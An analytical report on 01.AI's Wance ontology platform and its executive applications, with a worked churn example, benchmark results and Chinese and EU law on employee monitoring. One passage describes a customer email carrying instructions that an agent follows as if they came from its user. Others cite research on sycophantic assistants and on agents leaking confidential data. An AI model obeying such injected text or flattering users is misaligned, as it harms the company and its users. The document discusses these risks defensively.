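The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. The usual technical definition, "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", comes from *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (1993) by Gruber, a computer scientist at Stanford. A conceptualization is the set of things and relations that people take for granted when they discuss a subject. The specification describes them precisely enough for a program to use.

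For a company, one can write an ontology as five sets:

O = (T, P, L, R, A).

T contains the object types, such as customer and contract. P contains their properties, such as a contract's end date. L contains the link types, such as a customer signing a contract, and R contains rules, such as that every contract has exactly one customer. A contains the actions that people or agents may take, such as extending a contract, and the conditions for taking them. Gruber's definition does not require A, and most academic ontologies leave it out.

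The ontology itself contains no customer data, so engineers have to connect it to the company's systems. Each row about a customer then becomes an object with its own orders, invoices and complaints. Sharing one ontology saves a lot of work when a company has many systems. Translating directly between every pair of ten systems takes 45 translations (10 × 9 / 2), but translating each system into the ontology takes only ten.

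| | What it contains | Example | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database schema | The tables and columns of one database | A "status" column that holds whole numbers | Does not explain what 2 means, or where other systems keep the same customer |
| Knowledge graph | Individual facts, stored as links between things | Customer 17 signed contract 118 | Users can look facts up but usually cannot act on them |
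| Document retrieval | Passages that resemble the question | The minutes of a sales meeting | Cannot reliably add up figures or combine records |
| Ontology with actions | Types, links, rules and permitted actions | A sales director may extend a contract by up to a year | Contains no facts until someone connects the data |

In practice, knowledge graphs, ontologies and database schemas overlap. Many knowledge graphs have an ontology that defines which links they may contain. A careful database designer can also record links, rules and plain-language descriptions in a schema, though few old company databases have all three.

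### From Gruber to Palantir

Gruber wanted programs built by different people to share knowledge. Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila extended that aim to the whole internet in *The Semantic Web* (2001), which proposed that websites publish their content in a form that programs could interpret. The article opens with software agents that find a clinic for a patient and arrange the appointments. The standards that followed were more modest. RDF records facts as triples of subject, relation and object. OWL defines categories from which a program can draw simple conclusions, but neither standard includes a way to state who may book an appointment.

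王 argues that such projects failed because people could look at their models but could not act through them. Another reason is that website owners had to label their pages by hand, while somebody else got most of the benefit. 王 also counts IBM's Watson among the failures, but it fits poorly because it mainly searched ordinary text and scored possible answers.

Palantir, the American data-software company that Lee takes as his model, built actions into the ontology. In a paper on its AI platform, the company describes its Ontology as "designed to represent the decisions in an enterprise, not simply the data". 王 compares objects to nouns, links to prepositions and actions to verbs. A conventional reporting layer can count deliveries but cannot represent assigning a driver to one. In Palantir's version, "assign driver" is a defined action with a list of people who may use it, conditions that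 must be met and a record of each use.

A developer's analysis, *Palantir Ontology 数据结构分析,与ER/OOP/DDD有什么区别?*, distinguishes functions from actions. A function calculates something, such as a customer's total debt, without changing anything. An action writes a change back to the company's systems, so it needs permissions and an audit record. An agent can safely run many functions while looking for an answer, but a wrong action may cancel an order. According to 王, the software recommends how to allocate beds at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, and a member of staff confirms each decision.

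Vonng argues in *After the Debate, Let's Talk Seriously About 'Ontology'* that Palantir's Ontology, despite its philosophical name, is technically data modelling, and warns of another round of inflated concepts in China's technology industry. Vonng is right about most of the components. Object types resemble tables, links resemble the keys that connect tables, and programmers have long written controlled procedures for changing records. The main difference is that a company keeps all of this in one place and gets its departments to agree on it. That is organisational work as much as software, and it is probably what customers are paying for.

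### A worked example

This invented example follows common practice in data integration, and Wance's own method may differ in detail. On 20 August, the sales director of a company that makes bearings asks, "Which large customer may we lose this quarter?" Five systems contain relevant information.

| System | Name in the record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Lanting Machinery Co., Ltd. | Sales of 42 million yuan in 12 months; an invoice for 6 million yuan is 38 days overdue |
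| Sales software | Lanting Group | Contract ends 31 December; renewal "80% likely", entered on 3 June |
| Contract archive | Lanting Machinery Co., Ltd. | Signed amendment: contract ends 30 September |
| Service desk | LT Wuxi | 9 complaints about late deliveries since 1 July, up from 2 in the whole previous quarter |
| Meeting transcript, 12 August | Lanting | The customer's head of purchasing mentions that a rival's bearings have passed testing |

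**Matching the names.** The software first has to work out which records are about the same customer. Every registered Chinese company has an 18-character credit code, so the task is easy where two systems both store it. Salespeople often leave it out. Software then has to weigh weaker clues, and the classic method comes from Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969):

odds of a match = prior odds × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

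For each detail, m is how often it agrees when two records belong to the same customer, and u is how often it agrees by chance. Suppose the accounting system has 1,000 customers, so the prior odds that any one of them is "Lanting Group" are about 1 to 1,000. The word "Lanting" agrees in 90% of true matches and 0.2% of false ones, so m/u is 450. The city agrees in 95% and 10%, so m/u is 9.5. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives odds of about 4.3 to 1, or a probability of 81%.

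Lanting Logistics, a sister company in the same city, gets the same 81%, although the sales record can belong to only one of the two companies. The record has the same purchasing department telephone number as Lanting Machinery. If this number agrees in 60% of true matches and 0.01% of false ones, the odds that the record belongs to Lanting Machinery rise to more than 25,000 to 1.

Wrongly merging the two companies' records would add the logistics company's debts to the machinery company's account, and somebody in finance would probably notice. A missed match is harder to spot. "LT Wuxi" shares no word with the other names, so the software has to connect it through a delivery address or a contact person. If it fails, the answer will leave out the nine complaints.

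The sales software and the contract archive give different end dates for Lanting's contract. A sensible rule is to trust a signed document over a salesperson's entry, which makes the date 30 September. If the software used the salesperson's date instead, Lanting would be missing from this quarter's answer. Always using the newest entry would work today but fail as soon as a salesperson saved the old date again. The signed-document rule works only if someone has scanned the amendment and the software has read the date correctly.

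The 80% estimate was one salesperson's opinion in June, and the August meeting is a reason to doubt it. This conflict is different because no rule can turn either into the true probability of renewal, so the software should keep both, with their dates.

**Writing the query.** The model now translates the question into something that a database can answer. The ontology defines a large customer as one that bought at least 20 million yuan of goods in the past 12 months. Without that definition, the model might choose profit or number of employees instead, and the result would look just as convincing. The query selects every customer c for which

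sales(c) ≥ 20 million yuan, 20 August ≤ end(c) ≤ 30 September and signals(c) ≥ 2.

The warning signals are an invoice more than 30 days overdue, complaints that have at least doubled, and a rival mentioned in a meeting. Lanting has all three. However, the query excludes a customer that bought 19 million yuan of goods. It also excludes every customer that buys order by order, because these customers have no contract and so no end date, even though they can leave at any time.

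The sales director receives Lanting's name, the end date and the three signals, each with a link to the original record. The answer also includes the sales software's conflicting date and estimate, so that someone can correct them. Lee promises this kind of evidence for the chief executive's application that runs on Wance.

Links let the director check the facts but not the conclusion drawn from them. A head of purchasing who mentions a rival seven weeks before a renewal may be planning to switch suppliers, or may just want a lower price. The salesperson who was at the meeting can better judge which, and a good system would prompt the director to ask them.

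**Checking permissions.** Suppose a regional manager asks the same question but isn't allowed to read the transcript of 12 August. It is safer for the software to run the whole query with the manager's own permissions, because an answer that used the transcript would reveal something about the meeting even if the link were hidden. The manager still sees Lanting, which has two other signals, but a customer with one visible signal and one hidden one would disappear from the list. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same question, and each needs to know that the answer may be incomplete.

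The software has to enforce these limits outside the model, because the model cannot reveal the transcript if the database never returns it. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Huang, Prabhakar, Thorat and colleagues tested agents on simulated sales and service data and found that they almost never protected confidential information unless the prompt included instructions to do so. Those instructions helped, but often made the agents worse at their tasks.

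**Taking action.** The agent proposes a meeting with Lanting and a 3% discount. The director may arrange the meeting, but the discount also needs the finance director's approval, so the software waits for it and records who approved what and when. The record makes people accountable, but they can still approve a bad discount. Text from outside the company can also mislead an agent. For example, a customer's email may contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user. Permissions limit the damage by blocking actions such as price changes even when the agent has been misled.

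Small errors compound across these steps. If matching, conflict resolution, the query, the reading of the evidence and the permission check each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all five work together about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

### Experiments on data layers

Suppliers of such software most often cite a 2023 experiment. In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*…, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob put 43 questions about an insurance company's database to GPT-4. It answered 16.7% correctly when it wrote queries for the database directly, and 54.2% when it wrote them for a knowledge graph with an ontology over the same data. The gap was widest for questions that drew on many tables. GPT-4 answered none of those correctly when it queried the database directly, and between 35% and 39% when it used the graph. All three researchers worked at data.world, which sold knowledge-graph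 software.

It is unclear which part of the graph helped, because someone had given its objects and links readable names, while the database had only its technical schema. GPT-4 therefore had more information with the graph. A second experiment suggests that such information matters a lot in any form. In *Can LLM Already Serve as a Database Interface?* (2023), Li, Hui, Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4 short written hints about what the values in a database meant, but no ontology. Its accuracy on their development questions rose from 30.9% to 46.4%.

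An ontology can also catch mistakes, which is harder to do with loose notes. In a 2024 follow-up, *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda had software check each query against the ontology's rules. For example, a query that asked for a customer's end date would fail because only contracts have one. The model then tried to repair the query, and if it could not, the system marked the question as unknown. This raised accuracy to about 72%, with another 8% of questions marked as unknown and the remaining 20% answered wrongly.

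Later tests used data closer to what a large company has. *Spider 2.0*, which Lei, Chen, Ye and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, contains 632 tasks based on real business databases, some with more than 1,000 columns. An agent using OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of them, compared with 91.2% of the tasks in the older, simpler Spider test. Models have improved greatly since then, so the score is weak evidence of what Wance can do now. The difference between the tests still matters because a supplier's demonstration usually resembles the simpler one.

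LinkedIn's experience is closer to 01.AI's business. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal chatbot that answers employees' questions about company data. It uses a knowledge graph built from table descriptions, past queries, internal wikis and code. More than 300 people used the chatbot each week, but experts rated only 53% of its answers to a set of test questions as correct or close to correct, even though LinkedIn has skilled engineers and well-kept data by most companies' standards.

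Stronger models will probably make parts of an ontology unnecessary, because a good model can often guess from the data that two columns both contain customer numbers. The company's own definitions should stay useful for longer than these technical descriptions, since a model cannot guess that finance sets the threshold for large customers at 20 million yuan if nobody has written that down.

All these tests used questions with answers that someone could look up. Predicting whether a customer will leave is different, because testing the prediction means waiting to see who leaves. Suppose a company has 200 large customers and loses 10 of them in a quarter. A system that flags 8 of those 10, and wrongly flags one in ten of the other 190, produces 27 warnings, 19 of them false. The system could still be useful, since 27 telephone calls cost little compared with a lost customer. But an executive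 who remembers only the eight correct warnings will overrate it, and offering a discount after every warning would mean giving 19 discounts to customers who would have stayed anyway.

### How fast, and how new

Lee has claimed that setting up the system takes one or two months. In June 2026 he gave Huxiu a wider range, saying that getting from a demonstration to a usable product might take a day, a week or one or two months, because AI had made customisation easier than ever. He did not give Huxiu a customer's name or a project's start and finish dates.

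Judging by his other remarks, one or two months seems to be the favourable case. At the July launch he said that the map takes time to build and the navigation system takes time to adjust, while the operating system is fairly standard, according to 钛媒体. Investment firms, whose data is already mostly digital, are easier to serve than traditional manufacturers. According to 01.AI's launch text, delivery and deployment were under way for the first major customers of its application for chief executives, so there were few completed projects from which to calculate an average.

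The technical part could well be that quick. Suppose ten systems have 50 important tables each, and a model drafts a description of every table. An engineer who takes 15 minutes to check each draft needs 125 hours, or about three weeks. It may take longer to get marketing and finance to agree on what counts as a customer, or to get permission to read records of the chief executive's meetings. *Make AI Work*, a page on 01.AI's website, describes the company's engineers working alongside the customer's teams to connect data, build prototypes and test them. One or two months is believable for a few questions that draw on three or four systems, but much less so for a whole industrial group.

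Lee also claims that 01.AI's ontology is a generation ahead of Palantir's. 01.AI calls it "Ontology 2.0", which implies the same thing. The company's page for *AI Native*, Lee's 2026 book, uses that name for the business map. According to 李, the reasoning behind the claim is that 01.AI puts more emphasis on data that changes in real time, such as meetings, emails and sales records, which the system has to keep extracting and checking.

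Palantir also advertises live data, using the phrase "real-time" in the first sentence of its own description. Its *Connecting Agents to Decisions* (2026) uses the phrase again for decisions that people and agents make together. Other suppliers have similar designs. Extreme Networks' *Two Agentic Systems Can Use Identical Data* describes an ontology, a live operational context, a context for each agent's task and a layer that controls what agents do, which is close to Lee's map, navigation system and operating system. These are all suppliers' descriptions of their own products, and they may exaggerate as much as 01.AI does.

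Other suppliers also sell the basic structure. Alibaba Cloud's *Ontology building*, a technical documentation page, describes a tool that uses a language model to help define object types, link types and action types. Yonyou, a large Chinese supplier of business software, announced what it calls a Large Ontology Model in February 2026, more than four months before the Wance launch (Yonyou, 2026). 01.AI may be better at extracting facts from meetings and chat messages, which contain much of the useful information, but it has published no comparison to show this.

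In the June interview, Lee called the ontology the core of Palantir and the point on which 01.AI most resembled it. At the July launch, 智东西 reports, he said that 01.AI had three applications that Palantir lacked and sold to countries that Palantir did not serve. A Huxiu commentary later that month concluded that 01.AI was following Palantir's method and still depended on staff working closely with each customer.

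At the launch, 01.AI said its own orders had grown fivefold and twice as many of its sales leads were turning into deals since it began using its applications. Lee's personal selling could explain much of that growth, and neither figure compares 01.AI's software with Palantir's. A large customer could run a fairer test by giving both suppliers the same records and fifty questions about last year, since it already knows which customers left that year.

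## The applications for chief executives, sales heads and investors

Executives use Wance through three applications that 01.AI announced on 7 July 2026. Boss AI is for chief executives, Top Sales AI for heads of sales, and Investment Officer AI for people who decide on investments. The company's English website calls the last two TopSales AI and Investor AI. Each application gathers records from many systems, compares them and gives one senior person a short list of things to act on.

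| Application | What goes in | What the software does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss AI | Meeting minutes, emails, chat messages, accounts, service tickets, code submissions | Looks for risks and opportunities and records promises | Daily priorities, warnings with evidence, tasks and reminders |
| Top Sales AI | Sales records, calls, proposals, quotes, contracts, delivery data | Judges how sound each deal is | A forecast, the five most urgent matters, next steps for each team |
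| Investment Officer AI | Business plans, accounts, interviews, due-diligence reports, public information | Checks facts and stages a debate between agents | Valuations, proposed deal terms and a recommendation |

At the launch, Yao Can, 01.AI's head of product, summed up their purpose in a formula, which 智东西 reports:

improvement in financial results = efficiency of execution × quality of decisions.

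Yao added that a company running in the wrong direction loses more the faster it runs. The formula expresses this if a bad decision counts as a negative number, because greater efficiency then increases the loss. But 01.AI gives no way to measure either factor, so the formula is only a slogan.

### Boss AI

Lee gave the example of asking Boss AI which risks he needed to know about from last week's management meetings, especially those he had missed. According to 01.AI's launch text in Caijing, the software lists the risks with its reasons and the evidence. A dashboard would be little help, because a problem mentioned in a meeting may take months to appear in the accounts.

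Boss AI scans the company's records continuously. When it finds a problem, it estimates how serious it is, which parts of the business are affected, who is responsible and how urgently the chief executive should step in. It can then turn the chief executive's decision into tasks and meetings, and track the decision's effect on revenue, costs and cash.

It also keeps a "ledger of commitments". If the head of delivery promises a prototype by Friday, the software records the name, the task and the date. On Friday it checks the project records and sends a reminder if it finds no sign of the prototype. This is useful because people forget promises, but spoken promises are often vague. "We should have something by Friday" could be a commitment or a hope, and recording every hope as a commitment will soon annoy users.

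Other companies sell software that sends similar reminders. Bloomberg Law's *Meet the New AI Coworker Who Won't Stop Snitching to Your Boss* (2026) describes Junior, an "AI employee" from the start-up Kuse AI. At 5:47 one Monday morning, Junior began messaging a sales team that had sent three proposals without scheduling any follow-ups.

Chief executives can also ask Boss AI how to do their job better. 李 reports that the software goes through meeting records and points out remarks that were out of place. Lee argues that employees are too embarrassed to correct the boss, whereas AI is not. He is probably right about the employees, but language models often tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) found this in all five assistants tested, partly because the people who rate answers during training tend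 to prefer agreement. Boss AI is also supposed to learn how its chief executive makes decisions. That should make its suggestions easier to accept, but the software may also learn the chief executive's bad habits.

### Top Sales AI

Sales forecasts usually multiply the value of each deal by the chance of winning it, and the salesperson often estimates that chance. A 10-million-yuan deal at 80% adds 8 million to the forecast. If the real chance is 30%, it should add only 3 million, and ten such deals would leave the forecast 50 million yuan too high.

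Top Sales AI checks the salesperson's estimate against other records. The product page, *TopSales AI*, lists eight things it examines:

- the customer's intentions
- the certainty of the budget
- whether all the decision-makers are involved
- how well the product fits
- the competition
- the return on the effort
- the risk in delivery
- the likelihood of payment

The last two matter because a signed order is worth little if the supplier cannot deliver or the customer does not pay.

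On each deal, one agent researches the customer, another drafts a solution, a third calculates a quote and a fourth estimates the customer's return on investment. The sales, delivery, finance and legal teams use the same record. The sales head gets a daily list of the five matters that most need attention. People can confirm important actions before the software takes them. A company using the agents keeps its existing sales software.

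01.AI says the application also learns from deals that the company won, lost, delayed or abandoned. But the application also recommends where to send scarce staff, so its scores can affect the outcomes it learns from. If it gives a good deal a low score, the company may withdraw its best engineers and then lose the deal. The software would then learn from the loss that its low score was correct. A company could guard against this by continuing to staff a few randomly chosen low-scoring deals. It should also check whether deals that the software rates at 80% close about 80% of the time. 01.AI has published no figures for this comparison.

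### Investment Officer AI

Before an investment committee meets, Investment Officer AI compares the target company's business plan with the due-diligence report and industry data. It might find that the customer count is 200 in the plan but 120 in the interview notes. The product page, *Investor AI*, also advertises a broader search for new markets, partnerships and acquisitions.

The software then simulates the committee's debate. Separate agents play experts on the market, the industry, the product, technology, finance, law and risk. Another agent objects, looking for weaknesses in the revenue assumptions, costs, technical advantages, valuation, ability to deliver and plans for selling the stake. A chair agent combines the arguments into a recommendation. The application also produces valuations for several scenarios and, based on the risks it finds, proposes conditions for completing the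 deal and clauses that protect the investor.

After the investment, the software works backwards from the return the investor wants. Suppose a fund pays ten times a company's annual revenue and hopes to triple its money in five years, but expects buyers to pay only six times revenue by then. Revenue has to grow by a factor of

3 × 10 / 6 = 5,

which is about 38% a year, or more if the company issues new shares. A spreadsheet can do the same sum, but the software can repeat it whenever new accounts arrive.

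Lee hopes the debate will keep the software from sticking to its first judgment. 澎湃新闻 reports that he thinks agents with different roles can examine a deal from several angles without regard for rank or favours. But agents that run on the same model and read the same documents will share many mistakes, which limits how much a majority can improve on a single agent. If seven agents were each right 70% of the time, a majority of them would be right about 87% of the time with independent mistakes, but only 70% with identical ones.

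Experiments on such debates have had mixed results. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li, Torralba and colleagues had copies of ChatGPT debate arithmetic problems, which raised accuracy from 67% to 82%. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit and colleagues, 2024), a broader comparison, found that debate did not reliably beat simpler methods, such as asking one model several times and combining its answers. Both papers tested debate on questions with known answers, unlike the questions an investment committee faces.

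The agent that objects may help less than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that people came up with more original ideas after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing someone play devil's advocate. An agent told to object will also find something wrong with every deal, so the committee still has to decide which objections matter.

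### What was in use and what was on sale

Boss AI was at the earliest stage in July, closer to a pilot than a finished product, with its first deployments still under way. 01.AI said it had confidential agreements with several international customers, including a large Asian manufacturer, and was developing the modules jointly with them. These included the modules for scanning company records and tracking promises, which are central to the product.

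01.AI said that several leading investment firms had already started to use Investment Officer AI, with considerable returns. Those returns would be hard to know so soon, since venture investments usually take years to pay off. The company's main example for Top Sales AI was its own sales team. *Make AI Work* lists all three products with an invitation to book a consultation, but no prices.

01.AI also makes large claims about the experience behind each application. It says Boss AI draws on conversations with more than a thousand chief executives. Lee spoke of several hundred in the past year, and Huxiu reported more than a hundred, although the figure of more than a thousand includes conversations held by managers other than Lee. 01.AI also says Top Sales AI contains more than 20 years of its business practice. The company was only three years old, so this must refer to its employees' earlier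 careers.

The claim for Investment Officer AI is easier to believe because the product draws on 17 years of investing at Sinovation, Lee's own firm. Rival investors may worry about giving their confidential deals to software from a competitor's founder. Installing it on their own machines would remove much of the risk, as long as 01.AI's engineers could not take the data away.

### The fivefold rise in orders

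01.AI's best-known evidence comes from its own use of the applications. It says that after it began using them, the value of its orders grew fivefold and the share of leads that became deals rose sharply. It describes the second increase as *tisheng liang bei*, which literally means an increase of 200%, or a tripling, though people often use the phrase for a doubling.

01.AI does not say which periods its claimed fivefold increase compares. They are probably shorter than a year, because orders in 2025 came to about 500 million yuan and Huxiu puts the company's target for all of 2026 at 1.5 to 2 billion, below the 2.5 billion that a fivefold increase would require. Orders had passed 1.5 billion yuan by May 2026, which would be a fivefold increase if orders in the same months of 2025 were 300 million.

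The value of orders is the product of three things:

orders = number of leads × share that become deals × average value of a deal.

If the conversion rate doubled, the number of leads and the average deal size must together have grown by a factor of 2.5 to give a fivefold rise. If it tripled, the factor is about 1.7. So more leads, larger deals or both also contributed, even if the software caused the whole improvement in conversion.

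01.AI's change of strategy probably made its deals larger. Huxiu reports that the company had moved from selling standard models to pursuing contracts worth hundreds of millions of yuan, and that a few large customers accounted for most of its orders. One extra contract of that size could change the growth figure considerably. Lee was also meeting government leaders and chief executives around the world, and many customers bought because they trusted him personally. He says his team now wins more of the deals without him.

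In the July interview that 钛媒体 published, he also said that the conversion rate was bound to rise because customers had become more anxious to act and more aware that they needed help. Those changes would have raised the rate for ordinary sales software too.

The timing is also unclear. In the same interview, Lee said that he had begun using Boss AI, and that his heads of sales and investment had begun using the other two applications. If they started shortly before the launch, most of the growth came before they used the applications. Early versions may have contributed to that growth, but 01.AI has not said when it introduced them.

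A fair test would assign leads at random, half to salespeople who use the software and half to salespeople who don't. It would need about 200 leads in each group to reliably detect a rise in conversion from 10% to 20%. 01.AI has had contact with several hundred potential customers, which is barely enough for such a test, but a large company with thousands of leads could run one easily.

There is less evidence from customers. When a journalist asked for measurable improvements at one customer, Lee described a very large investment firm with nearly 100 staff. He said Investment Officer AI had analysed many deals for the firm in two fields that its own team did not fully cover, and that the firm was delighted, but he gave no figures. This is a single example chosen by the seller, and it doesn't show whether other firms were less pleased or whether the deals made money.

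An investor might test the software on old deals whose results are known. This can make the software look better at picking companies than it is, because the model's training data may include what later happened to them. The software could then recommend a start-up partly because the training data included the news that it went public. Testing on deals made after the model was trained avoids this problem, but the investor has to wait years for the results.

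### Software that reads staff meetings

Boss AI can only warn a chief executive about meetings they missed if it reads what other people said in them. 李 reports that a chief executive can also ask it what a particular employee is working on. 01.AI presents this openness as an advantage, promising in *AI Native* to make "talent observable". The product page, *Boss AI*, lists "people risks" among the signals the software identifies in key teams but does not define the term. An obvious example would be an important engineer who seems likely to resign.

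A company has good reason to want such a warning, since it could then offer the engineer a rise or a more interesting project. But meeting records and messages are weak evidence of what someone plans to do. A person who has gone quiet may be job-hunting, or may have a sick child. A false alarm about an employee can do more harm than one about a customer, which usually leads only to an unnecessary telephone call. The manager may pass the employee over for promotion, believing that they are leaving anyway. The employee may then resign, which would make the prediction look correct.

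*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), by Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues, combined 94 samples of workers and found practically no link between monitoring and performance, and a small link with higher stress. Employees reacted better when monitoring was open and less intrusive. Most of the systems studied were simpler than Boss AI, which might do more good by finding problems that nobody had reported. But it might also make problems harder to find, because employees who know that software reads their messages may discuss bad news in person instead.

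The usual defence of such software is that the chief executive still decides. This keeps a program from dismissing people by itself, but it is a weaker safeguard when the program chooses what the chief executive reads. In a company of 10,000 people, the chief executive cannot check warnings that the software never gave, and may know some employees only from its summaries. Links to the evidence help if someone opens them and asks the employee for an explanation.

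### What Chinese and EU law require

China's Personal Information Protection Law lets an employer process staff data without consent where this is necessary for human-resources management under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. To rely on this exception, an employer would need such rules or a contract in place before using Boss AI. The Labour Contract Law requires the employer to discuss rules that directly affect employees' interests with staff or their representatives, and to publish them. The employer also has to tell staff what it collects and why, and collect no more than the purpose needs, so reading every chat message just to track project deadlines would be hard to justify.

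An employer that uses personal data for automated decisions must first assess the effect on the people concerned and keep the assessment for at least three years. Staff may ask for an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and may refuse one that a computer made alone. The right to refuse does not cover a decision that a person, such as the chief executive, really made, but the employer's other duties still apply. The Labour Contract Law also limits the grounds for dismissal, and a prediction that someone will resign is not one of them.

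Sales calls and emails also contain data about the customer's employees. The human-resources exception does not cover these employees because they work for someone else, so a company that uses Top Sales AI needs another legal basis, such as consent.

The EU's AI Act gives less weight to whether a person makes the decision. It classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. The Act exempts some systems that only do minor preparatory work, but not those that profile individuals. A tool that assesses which employees may leave would almost certainly fall under the high-risk rules, while one that only tracks project deadlines might not.

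As the supplier of a high-risk system, 01.AI would have to manage the system's risks, document it, test its accuracy and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The employer would have to inform workers and their representatives before using the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. Workers could ask for an explanation of decisions that seriously affected them.

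These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest. The EU's general data-protection law, the GDPR, already applies to staff data.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover the analysis of written text. Boss AI could therefore look for signs of frustration in a transcript without breaking the ban, but not in the speaker's tone of voice. Top Sales AI, which analyses calls to work out customers' attitudes, would have to avoid inferring the salesperson's mood from the same recordings.

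Lee says Europe and America are not priorities for 01.AI. The AI Act could still apply to some of 01.AI's Asian customers, because it covers foreign companies when people use a system's output in the EU. A Chinese manufacturer that ran Boss AI in Shenzhen would come under the Act if managers at its Hungarian factory used the results to evaluate their staff.

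## How contracts are won, priced and delivered

Companies usually buy business software through the IT department, which compares products and often invites suppliers to bid. 01.AI tries to reach the customer's chief executive before anyone there has written down what the customer wants, an approach it calls the top-leader project (*yihaowei gongcheng*). Lee does much of the selling himself. A full contract combines consulting, software and engineers who work inside the customer's organisation.

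### The stages of a contract

01.AI has not published a standard contract, but Lee's interviews and the company's website describe most of the steps.

| Stage | What happens | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Lee gives a speech or meets the chief executive | No fee mentioned |
| Consulting | 01.AI and the customer's leaders choose which problems to work on | A set fee, below McKinsey's |
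| Pilot | Engineers build a prototype on the customer's data | Unpublished |
| Installation | Engineers connect live systems and adapt the software | Unpublished |
| Subscription | The customer uses the platform and applications | Separate subscriptions, prices unpublished |
| Further applications | 01.AI adds software for other executives | More subscriptions, prices unpublished |

Lee told Huxiu in June 2026 that he usually starts with a speech. Interested executives come to him afterwards, he approaches others himself, and his team books some meetings in advance. On a trip to Switzerland he can see 30 chief executives in two days. At ten hours of meetings a day, that would be 40 minutes each, enough to learn what worries a chief executive but not how the company works. Lee says he studies each person beforehand, listens more than he talks, and designs a proposal afterwards.

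The paid work starts with consulting. *Make AI Work* describes a plan that 01.AI draws up with the client's chief executive and other leaders, covering the technology, the products, the delivery milestones and the expected return. Lee told the Financial Times that 01.AI won't work with companies that have not digitised enough, because the job would take too long and cost too much. The Chinese translation he published puts this more gently, saying that 01.AI advises such companies to lay the groundwork first.

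Forward-deployed engineers then build a prototype and, if it works, can extend it to the customer's live systems. This order probably varies. Lee told Huxiu that management software is easier to sell than consulting alone because executives can see what it is for, so some customers may well ask for an application first.

Further applications should be the most profitable part of the business. Suppose the first takes 600 engineer-days, including 400 spent connecting data and agreeing on definitions. A second application of similar complexity can reuse most of that work. If it needs only 100 days of new connections, it takes 300 days in total.

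### How many meetings become contracts

Lee said in the June interview that he had met more than a hundred chief executives one to one in the past year, about half of them Chinese. He said 10% to 15% of approaches led to a contract. He counts 2,000 to 3,000 companies as targets and says 01.AI has contacted 500 to 600 of them.

It is unclear whether the 10% to 15% is a share of Lee's own hundred meetings, which would mean 10 to 15 contracts, or of all the companies 01.AI has contacted, which would mean 50 to 90. 01.AI had reported 1.5 billion yuan of orders by May 2026, so the average contract would be worth 100 to 150 million yuan in the first case and 17 to 30 million in the second. Lee described top-leader projects as on the scale of ten million yuan, which fits the second case better. However, the figures don't cover exactly the same period, and a few huge orders could distort either average.

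Other accounts suggest many more meetings. 企业家杂志's *放弃热门通用大模型，李开复 65 岁二次创业，道出 AI 行业真相* (2026) describes Lee as seeing dozens of chief executives every week. Even 20 a week would be about 1,000 a year, so this probably describes his busiest weeks or includes people who came to hear him speak.

01.AI has contacted between a sixth and a third of its targets. If it eventually signed 10% to 15% of all its targets, it would have 200 to 450 customers. The rate could well fall, because a company normally starts with the prospects it knows best. But a company that refuses at first may change its mind. Lee told 钛媒体 in July that some of the several hundred companies 01.AI had approached earlier, including ones its products had failed to impress, were now starting to produce results.

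The rate is higher than the estimate Lee gave the Financial Times, that perhaps one company in a hundred was ready for the kind of transformation he sells. The two numbers can both be right, since executives who hear Lee speak and then ask to see him are already more interested than most.

### Why 01.AI avoids the IT department and small tenders

Lee thinks a chief information officer, the head of IT, is usually the wrong person to lead an AI strategy, because the job of keeping the company's systems running rewards caution. 李 reports that Lee complains many IT heads treat AI as another large software package, like SAP or Yonyou, and buy models and agents for marginal problems. 01.AI wants customers to appoint a chief AI officer who works directly with the chief executive, and supplies someone if the customer has nobody suitable. In the English text of the Financial Times interview that person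 is a chief AI officer, while in Lee's Chinese version it is a forward-deployed engineer. The difference matters to the customer because a chief AI officer, unlike an engineer who installs the system, may also decide what to buy from 01.AI.

Lee also argues that middle managers who fear for their jobs have reasons to delay a system that compares sales, finance and delivery records. Because such a system crosses departmental boundaries, he thinks only the chief executive can tell all of them to take part. Wang Ruoyu, a co-founder of the software company Workstream, made a similar point at a round table in May that Huxiu describes in its July commentary. Wang said that without pressure from top management, inefficient departments cancel out local improvements, and the employees who are good with AI may suffer for it.

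01.AI is less strict about this in practice. Lee told 钛媒体 that his team sometimes first approaches a customer through the chief information officer. The team would eventually need the officer's help, because the IT department controls the passwords, permissions and security rules for the systems that Wance has to read.

A cautious IT head is also useful to the customer, because somebody has to ask where the data goes, what the system will cost in its third year and what happens if the supplier fails. A chief executive is less likely to ask these questions after hearing Lee's sales argument. Huxiu's commentary summarises that argument as a choice between crushing competitors with AI and being crushed by them, and calls it selling anxiety.

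01.AI's objection to small tenders is mostly about money. Chinese companies often award contracts to the lowest bidder, and Lee told Huxiu that many AI projects are worth only between a few hundred thousand and about a million yuan. He doesn't want business that loses money on every order. Huxiu's *曾经最像“中国OpenAI ”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (2026) cites an industry estimate that 01.AI's employees cost 200 to 300 million yuan a year, or roughly a million each for a workforce of about 240. At that rate, a 500,000-yuan contract pays for two engineers for three months, with nothing left for selling, support or delays, while a 20-million-yuan contract pays for 20 engineers for a year.

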